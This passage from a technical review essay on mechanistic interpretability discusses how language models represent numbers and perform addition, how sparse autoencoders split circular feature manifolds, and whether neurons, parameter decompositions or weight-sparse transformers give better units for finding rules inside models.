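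This is good evidence of a reusable part. The feature applies to any numbers with the right last digits, in very different kinds of text, and replacing it changes the answer as the rule for last digits predicts. But it covers only one of the 55 pairs of digits in the table (ignoring order), and a model could have learned each pair separately. Haiku therefore seems to combine a general procedure with a memorised table, much as people do when they add on paper. It is unclear how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

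When asked how it had got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for its answer showed the same parallel paths as before. Haiku can state the rule taught in schools while using a different method, so even good evidence that a model represents a rule would not show that the model follows it.

### Numbers on a helix

In a 2024 paper, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm. They found many individual neurons that responded to rough sizes or remainders, each making some answers more likely. Ameisen and colleagues reached a similar view of Haiku, since almost none of its features represented the complete answer until the last layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, including some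 for the last digit of the sum and some for the tens digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers and came to a different conclusion. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they described the activation for a number a using nine quantities. One is a itself, and the others are four pairs:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

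Each pair places the number on a circle that repeats every T steps. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a corkscrew, so they called the whole structure a generalised helix. The table shows how far round each circle the numbers in our example lie:

| Number | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 59 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 59 |
| 95 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 95 |

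The third row is the sum of the first two, starting again from zero whenever a circle is complete. The largest circle would be enough in principle, but the smaller ones make neighbouring answers easier to tell apart. For example, 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle, but they are 36 degrees apart on the circle for T = 10 and on opposite sides of the circle for T = 2.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this structure by giving GPT-J a sum with one number changed and inserting the helix for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for inserting the original activation and 6.1 for an equally large description from principal component analysis. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. On three other tasks, including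 multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than principal component analysis, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that language models add by rotation, like the small network. Their evidence was incomplete because they could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices, which is the step that does the adding.

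The two accounts overlap, since "ends in 5" is a position on the circle for T = 10, and "about 92" is a rough position on the line or the largest circle. They are not identical, because Ameisen and colleagues also found features for sums that start with certain digits, and these features don't fit a few smooth waves. Both accounts allow for several methods in one model, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that exact computation and heuristics can coexist.

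If a fixed set of heuristics picks out the right answer for every pair of numbers in some range, the model has a procedure for that range, even though each heuristic gives only a partial clue. This procedure differs from the full rule for addition in how far the range extends. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that a small set of these heuristic neurons is shared between written sums, computer code and word problems, as the first test requires.

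### Longer numbers

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) uses a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. For 36 and 59, addition gives 95 and quus gives 5. Kripke asked what makes it true that the person meant addition all along, since their past answers fit both operations.

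Barman and colleagues conclude that good results on a fixed set of tests can't establish that a model has learned a rule. They trained small language models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. In some versions they added information about the numbers' values, and in another they marked each digit's position so that the model could line up the columns.

| Model and training | Lengths seen in training | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
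|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, plain text | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, number values added | 98% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number values added | 99% | 73% | 10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, digit positions marked | 92% | 73% | 34% |

A linear probe read the last digit of the sum correctly from the plain Llama model's activations only 13% of the time, close to chance. With the number values added, the probe succeeded 85% of the time, but the model still failed on longer numbers. A model can therefore represent the information a rule requires without having a procedure that works at every length.

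Barman and colleagues point out that longer numbers are also harder to represent, so some of these failures may happen because the model loses track of the digits before it starts to add. The large improvement from marking digit positions suggests that this is part of the problem. The models were also small, so the experiment doesn't show a limit of transformers in general. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), researchers verified the whole mechanism of a transformer trained to add n-digit numbers. When they put this transformer inside a larger untrained network and trained the combination to subtract as well, the new model reused much of the addition mechanism.

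Looking inside a model also provides evidence beyond its answers. A network that computes quus needs some part that responds differently once a number reaches 57. If researchers understand the whole mechanism and find no such part, they have good reason to think the network is adding instead, although a sceptic could raise the same doubt about how the mechanism will behave in future.

### Months, weekdays and a shared way to add

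Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. A model might therefore find the day three days after Friday by moving three steps around the circle, like the network trained on modular addition.

This guess is wrong for Llama 3.1 8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a circle at the word for the day or month. But the model combines the two parts of the question at the last token in layer 18, and a circle for the answer can't be reliably detected there until layers 22 to 25. In between, the model represents an ordinary number. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

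The researchers showed this by moving part of the model's activation from one prompt to another. When they moved it from the question about August into an ordinary sum, Llama tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Moving the activation from 6 + 8 into a question about months made Llama answer "February". On month questions that Llama got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the moved activation still produced the right sum in 63% of cases, so many errors arose when the model converted the sum into a month.

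Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP, perform most of this computation. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas removing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. The 28 divide into groups that each handle one circle, with T equal to 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For example, two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

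These neurons also help with the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the activation. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading for the starting point and the other for the number of steps. The formula for adding angles requires multiplying two such readings, and Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that this is why the neurons are arranged this way.

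This is the best evidence in a language model for a general procedure for addition. The same neurons are used for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and changing the represented sum changes the answer as the rule predicts. The neurons also mattered for prompts worded differently from those used to find them. But the occasional answer of 114 suggests that the procedure doesn't always keep track of the hundreds, and the study covers only one model and only questions that involve adding. The study also doesn't explain how 14 becomes February, the step where the rule about starting again after December must apply.

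The weekday circle is a warning for the study of features because the model doesn't use it for the calculation it seems suited to, even though the circle is easy to see and has an obvious meaning.

### How an SAE represents a circle

A circle is also hard for an SAE to represent, because the SAE has to build it from straight directions. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0). An SAE could represent every day with the same two features, one for each axis. Feature strengths can't be negative, so the SAE would add 1 to both coordinates and use its learned offset to subtract the 1s again. Or it could learn a separate feature for each day, pointing at that day.

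| Day | Strengths of the two shared features | Separate feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.00, 1.00 | "Monday" |
| Tuesday | 1.62, 1.78 | "Tuesday" |
| Wednesday | 0.78, 1.97 | "Wednesday" |
| Thursday | 0.10, 1.43 | "Thursday" |
| Friday | 0.10, 0.57 | "Friday" |
| Saturday | 0.78, 0.03 | "Saturday" |
| Sunday | 1.62, 0.22 | "Sunday" |

Both versions rebuild the seven points exactly. The two shared features preserve the circle, since their strengths change smoothly from day to day, but no one could guess what either feature means from its top examples. The separate features are easy to label, but the list doesn't show that Tuesday comes after Monday or that the days form a circle. The separate features are also sparser, with one active at a time instead of two, so SAE training tends to favour them if the dictionary is large enough.

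In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in general. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle. They say an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features can reconstruct all of it. The group should be no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which is two for a flat circle. If the SAE assigns different features to different regions, they say it tiles the manifold. Tiling is called shattering when the regions hardly overlap, as with one feature for each day. It is called dilution when many overlapping features are active at each point and no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

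The first test used artificial data made by adding together points from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The results depended largely on L0, the number of active features allowed. When L0 was very low, the SAEs shattered the shapes. They captured the shapes best at about four active features, and higher values led to dilution. So an SAE can keep a curve together only if its L0 suits the data, and a real model contains many different kinds of curves at once.

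Bhalla and colleagues examined curves and surfaces that represent quantities such as temperature, age, colour, years and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five kinds of SAE, including TopK and Matryoshka, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the shapes with small groups of features, and on average they needed many more features than the shapes had dimensions, an effect called dilution. Single features still favoured particular regions. For years, some fired on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. For weekdays, different features dominated around different days.

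These shapes affect what the model writes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. Strengthening a single feature instead pushes the activation in a straight line, which may take it off the curve. This could be one reason steering with single features often works badly.

Curves may also explain some of the differences between SAEs trained on the same model. Two SAEs can divide the same circle in different places, so their features don't match even though both describe the circle accurately. Bhalla and colleagues found little agreement between SAEs when they compared the directions of the features, but strong agreement when they compared how the features responded along a particular curve. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features from different runs lie in nearly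 the same region of the activation space.

### Finding the pieces that belong together

When an SAE has divided a curve into pieces and we don't know what to look for, searching for features with similar directions doesn't work well for finding the pieces that belong together. In the weekday example, the two shared features are at right angles, and the features for Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions.

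Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which features are active together. They fitted an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets and gives every pair of features a number called a coupling. This number is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for how often each fires and for indirect links through other features. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that two features belong to the same curve. Shared features should have positive couplings, while separate features for Monday and Tuesday should have negative ones because a token rarely stands for both.

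This method recovered the groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody was looking for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. But the comparison with other grouping methods used only three features for each of three known shapes, and a simpler measure of how often features are active together did about as well. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

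In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of its position in a line of text with a fixed width. They found that the character count lies on a curve, with many features that each cover part of it. For example, one feature might be active between 30 and 45 characters and another between 40 and 60. Together, the features specify the count, but someone reading the top examples of any one of them would see unrelated words that happen to fall in the same part of a line.

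The rule here is to start a new line when the next word won't fit, which means comparing the count with the width of the line and the length of the word. Even the whole curve is not this rule, because it represents only one of those quantities and the comparison has to happen in the weights. But anyone who treats each feature as a separate concept will probably miss that quantity, and will then have little chance of recognising the rule that uses it.

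### Chess and Othello

Board games allow a different check, because researchers can replay a game to determine exactly what is on every square and then test whether a feature matches it. Karvonen and colleagues did this in 2024 with SAEs for transformers that had learned to play chess and Othello, and recovered board states from the features.

This is good evidence that SAEs can find information that a model has computed, because a list of moves doesn't directly give the position of every piece. The correct labels are also known, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's description of a feature's top examples. Heap and colleagues also remark that chess SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, which makes the evidence more convincing.

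As Smith argued, however, a network can represent the board without having a feature for how knights move. There are only 336 ways for a knight to move from one square to another on an empty board. A network could learn them one by one and never make an illegal move, or it could have a procedure that works the same way from every square. Both networks would need to represent the board, so we can't distinguish them by recovering the board from their features. A better test would be to leave all knight moves from certain squares out of the training data and check whether the network still treats them as legal.

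### A game with hidden rules

The most direct search for features connected with a known rule uses a game in which the player has to discover the rule. In Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, a small transformer sees a board with nine objects and puts them into four buckets. It learns only whether the game accepts each move. One of two rules is in force throughout a game:

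| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The rules differ on every shape, so one informative move is enough to tell them apart. A sensible player picks a rule, tries it, and switches if the game rejects the move. In the examples Tan and colleagues show, the trained agent did this, starting with rule 2. In one game under rule 1, it first put a triangle into bucket 2. After the game rejected that move, the agent put a triangle into bucket 3 and continued correctly. Its weights did not change during these games, so it must have worked out the rule from its earlier moves.

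The researchers then trained an SAE on the agent's activations. One feature was active at the start of games when the agent put a circle into bucket 1. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected of a first guess between two equally likely rules. Another feature was active when the agent put a square into bucket 2. That move is right only under rule 1, and it was consistently correct when the feature was active. The features therefore distinguish a guess from a move made after the agent has learned which rule applies.

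Scores for simpler concepts were mixed. For each shape and bucket, Tan and colleagues selected the features that were right at least 80% of the time when active. At least one selected feature was active in 79% of the decisions involving a given shape and in all of those involving a given bucket. But when any of a bucket's selected features was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time. A group of features can be right this much less often than each feature alone because their mistakes add up. For example, if three features are active on the same 8 correct decisions and each is also active on 2 different wrong ones, each is right 80% of the time but the group is right on only 8 of 14 decisions.

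These features may represent particular moves rather than the rules. "Square into bucket 2" is only one line of the table for rule 1. A feature for the rule itself should be active after the agent has identified rule 1, whichever shape it moves next, and Tan and colleagues describe no such feature. They also trained the SAE partly to predict the agent's moves, which would encourage it to learn features for particular moves even if the agent represents the rule more generally.

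The study did not change any features during play, so it did not run the second test. To run it, researchers could record the activity that follows a rejected first guess and insert it into a game under rule 2. If this activity represents "rule 1 applies", the agent should start using rule 1 for all four shapes and make mistakes on each.

The third test needs more than two rules, because with only two the agent can store both and use the first result to choose between them. There are 24 ways to assign four shapes to four different buckets. An agent trained on some of these and tested on the rest would have to work out where each shape goes from the results of its moves, rather than rely on stored rules. If the same features helped it learn a new assignment, they would be much better candidates for parts of a general procedure.

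## Neurons and weights as alternative units

Researchers have to choose an SAE's size and sparsity, and retraining it gives partly different features. A model's own neurons and weights avoid these problems because everyone who examines the same model finds the same ones. They also have no reconstruction error, since they are the parts that do the computing. But people may not be able to understand them. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, and in 2026 several groups asked whether that was a mistake.

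### Circuits made of neurons

If features are closer than neurons to the units a model uses, a circuit made of features should need fewer parts. Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using the subject-verb agreement task from Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The measure m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, the researchers gave every part outside it its average value and calculated

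faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means every part is set to its average value. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 with nothing. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the opposite test, setting the circuit to its average values and keeping everything else. If m then falls to about 0, the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit.

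Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, and they were about as small as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the values in the MLP's output instead of the neurons. The matrix W₂ mixes the neurons together to produce that output, and circuits built from output values had to be about 100 times larger. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap between neurons and SAE features.

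Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model. Their method picked out 257 neurons for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From these, they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same kinds of groups Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. These results show that the step through Texas can be found without a transcoder, and in a model other than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

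A short list of neurons can still make a complicated diagram, though. When the researchers also pruned the links between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 links to reach just over 80% faithfulness. Their method freezes attention patterns, as attribution graphs do, so it can't show how attention finds a name to repeat.

### Why neurons look mixed

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that models store more concepts than they have dimensions. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the examples that made it popular. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find some of those examples.

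Many of them came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had more general neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of space forced networks to combine unrelated concepts, the smaller versions should have had more mixed neurons.

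The essay gives a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately as two "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures of meanings seem to come from a neuron's meaning expanding during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

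The InceptionV1 result is good evidence about that network, because the retraining changed the architecture while keeping size and data fixed. The estimate for language models is much less certain. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on what counts as one thing and on how far one looks into weak activations. Bricken and colleagues had found many neurons to be more mixed at those weak activations.

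Some overlap would remain even if every neuron had exactly one job. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be at right angles. The neuron also may not be the smallest useful unit. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed a method that, without running the model on any text, splits a neuron's weights into several directions, each connected with a small set of vocabulary items.

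### Defining a neuron by its role

A neuron can look mixed when one compares the passages that activate it, because passages with little in common on the surface may activate it for the same reason. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, therefore defines a neuron by its role in circuits. For each strong activation, the paper traces which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. It then groups activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron's main mode concerns Colorado, and a rare second mode concerns tornadoes.

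Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They report that setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations.

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

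The 95% is less impressive because it was measured on random text, where even a description that is far too broad can do well. Tests of SAE features on random text have the same problem. The simulation is a harder test because it measures an effect on the model. Writing new text that activates a neuron is also better evidence than finding existing text that does, though it provides little evidence about when the neuron stays off.

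### Larger models need more neurons

Those sparsity figures all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
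|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons kept fell as models got larger in all four families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so larger models needed more neurons for each token, which makes them harder to describe completely.

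The 92.2% figure also leaves out an expert in each layer that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, and the share fell to 12% when the test ranked all the neurons together. Some of the apparent cleanness may come from the router. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, so they can look specialised because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The researchers had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

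All of this is consistent with the claim that most neurons have a single function, since a model could have 286,000 interpretable neurons active on one token. It also fits the 200-neuron circuits, which explain only why the model prefers one form of a verb to another when everything else is held at its average. The rest of the prediction depends on the other neurons.

### Reading a neuron by what it writes

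Most descriptions of neurons, like most descriptions of SAE features, cover the text that makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead describes neurons by what they add to the residual stream. A neuron with activation a adds a × w, where w is a fixed list of numbers in the model's weights. The text affects only the size and sign of a, so if we can interpret w, we know what the neuron contributes on any text.

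They read it with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. A small change to the residual stream at one layer causes a roughly proportional change at the last layer, and a table of slopes, called a Jacobian, gives the proportions. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. If M is the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into logits, and we leave out a rescaling step, the scores for a neuron's output are

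scores = M J w

The older logit lens leaves out J, so it assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. Averaging in J separates an activation's general effect from its effect in a particular context. Suppose adding a little of w raises the logit of "John" by 0.4 in one prompt and 0.6 in another, while it raises the logit of "tool" by 1 in the first prompt and lowers it by 1 in the second. The averages are 0.5 and 0, so the lens that uses J shows "John" and not "tool".

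The lens can also show steps that a model never writes down. In an example from Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, someone asks a Qwen model how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" appears at the top of the lens's list on the way to the answer.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron whose inputs look mixed but whose output looks simple. It is active for two unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. The neuron is much like the output features that Arad and colleagues found in SAEs.

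In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. Facts were spread across many neurons, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure depends on what the lens can show. The lens has entries only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved version, the J++ lens, which discards groups of activations that give poor readings and shows intermediate steps more reliably. But a neuron might also contribute to something nobody has a word for, such as a half-finished estimate of latitude or a signal that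 controls where a later head attends. A list of words could miss that contribution or oversimplify it. This matters for rules because a neuron that helps to copy any word doesn't promote a particular one.

### What fixed meanings would change

If neurons' outputs keep their meaning across layers, composition is easier to trace because researchers don't have to match neurons between layers, as they do with SAE features. A neuron at layer 10 writes a vector w into the residual stream, and w means roughly the same thing when a neuron at layer 20 reads it.

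This can be true even though a feature's direction changed substantially between layers in the crosscoder results. A vector written at layer 10 may keep its effect while later layers add more vectors for the same concept. The sum of the vectors for "blue" would then point in a new direction at each layer, although none of the individual vectors had changed. A crosscoder captures the sum, while moving a neuron's output tests one of the vectors in it.

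Researchers can also calculate possible links between neurons from the model's own weights, whereas a transcoder's weights belong to an imitation of the MLP. But using neurons doesn't solve the other problem Ameisen and colleagues had with such links, which is that many may join parts that are never active together. In Gemma 3 27B, the links would also have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons per token.

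### Readable parts and complex behaviour

Someone can know what each part of a model does without knowing why the model behaves as it does. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, LessWrong, 2026) argues that explanations should predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and suggests asking whether an explanation tells us more than reading the prompt would. One proposed test is to invent a random system, give the model a list of observations from it, and ask for the next one. The model has to learn the pattern from the prompt, so a catalogue of neurons for Colorado and car parts may not help much to predict its answer.

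This objection to the catalogue is fair, and it is also the right kind of test for a rule. The best neuron-level answer is the addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, where Feucht and colleagues could predict the effects of their changes, but they already knew the rule for addition. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

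Neurons may be useful even when they are not fully explained. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs could steer a model about as well as trained methods. Such neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

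### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Neurons belong to MLPs, so studying them leaves out how attention heads come to attend to particular tokens. Parameter decomposition covers both MLPs and attention by dividing a model's weights, instead of its activations, into parts that each do a small piece of the computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores mechanisms in the weights, the weights are the natural place to search for them.

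Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Each of its parts was a list of numbers as long as the model's entire set of weights, so a thousand parts would take a thousand times the model's memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the parts much smaller by splitting each weight matrix into a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

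When W acts on an activation x, part 1 takes the dot product of v₁ with x and writes the result along u₁. Each part is therefore a small operation that reads one direction and writes another, unlike an SAE feature, which is a direction.

Any matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Training favors splits in which each token needs as few parts as possible. A small extra network estimates how much each token needs each part, from 0 to 1. The strict condition is that the unneeded parts can be off, on, or anything in between, in any combination, without changing the output. Suppose two parts push a logit by +3 and −3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit by 3, so the method has to count both as needed.

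*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to apply the approach to a full language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. During training, its version of the method also searches for the combination of unneeded parts that does the most damage. It found about 10,000 working parts in the model's attention and MLP matrices, and used an average of 205 per token.

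When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of working features grew roughly in proportion to the number available. The strict condition explains the difference. If the method split one mechanism into ten narrow versions and marked only one as needed, it would also have to allow the other nine to be on, and together they would write far too much and change the output. This is better evidence of a natural set of units than SAEs have provided, since a larger SAE usually finds more features. It doesn't guarantee that the units are right, and the researchers noticed that some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of their input.

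The cost is in how well the parts reproduce the model:

| Parts in use | Loss | Share of pretraining that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

The parts add up to nearly the original model, but the 205 or so that a token supposedly needs perform only as well as a model given 12% of the training. That is close to the 10% for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, which replaced one layer of a vastly larger model. Under a determined search for damaging combinations, the decomposition held up moderately well after 20 steps but broke down completely by 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a correct decomposition need not survive every attack.

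In the table, a rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.84 is less than 5%, but this small model had already reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training. So the 2.9% rise in loss from zeroing weak neurons in Qwen may be larger than it sounds, although the two models are too different for a direct conversion.

### Training a model with few connections

A more drastic option is to train a model that is easy to analyze. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero throughout training (all but about one in a thousand in the most extreme cases). Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so the model has less opportunity to spread a computation over many small connections.

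The researchers gave the models simple tasks in Python code and removed the parts that each task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss. These circuits have few links as well as few neurons, which addresses the weakness of neuron circuits.

But Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. They also had difficulty keeping the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. For now, these limits rule out building a leading model this way. Architectures may be moving slightly in this direction anyway. Arora and colleagues point out that mixtures of experts force most neurons to be inactive on any given token. This makes the activations sparse but not the weights, so each neuron can still have thousands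 of connections.

### Rules in the weights

Weights, unlike activations, stay the same from prompt to prompt, so a method that divides the weights ought to be well suited to finding rules. Bushnaq and colleagues' clearest candidate for a rule is a pair of parts in the second layer's attention, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. Both are in use on more than 96% of tokens, whatever the tokens are. The pair raises attention scores in several heads at once, most strongly at short distances. When the researchers removed different query parts, only removing the one in this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

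This does well on the first test for a rule, since the same parts work for almost any content. It partly passes the second, because the removal changed attention as predicted, but a change in attention is not yet a change in what the model writes. The operation simply looks at what came just before, with no condition that decides when to apply. Another query part in the same layer is more selective. It is active on forms of "to be" and interacts mainly with two key parts, one for "it" and one for words such as "there" that often come before "is". This is closer to one of Friedman and colleagues' skip-gram patterns than to a general rule.

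Looking at the previous token is only half of what a model needs to repeat what followed a word last time. It must also find an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current word. Heads that do this are called induction heads. Bushnaq and colleagues report that earlier work used parameter decomposition to identify them in a transformer trained on a toy version of the task. So the method can isolate this rule when a model has little else to learn, but finding it in a model that has learned many other things is much harder.

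The sparse transformers come closer to a complete rule in something like ordinary text. One task was to end a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. In the circuit that Gao and colleagues found, one neuron detects quotation marks and another records whether they are single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit works whatever the string contains, and it shows how attention finds its target as well as what it copies. The attribution graphs for "Aunt Sally" left out how attention finds its target. But since there are only two kinds of mark to copy, a table with two entries would work as well as a rule.

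The explanation of a circuit for nested brackets did better on the third test, which is whether an explanation correctly predicts new cases. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging signals from opening brackets over the whole text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should lower this average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. They understood the circuit well enough to predict where the model departs from the real rule. Their attempts to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones are still preliminary.
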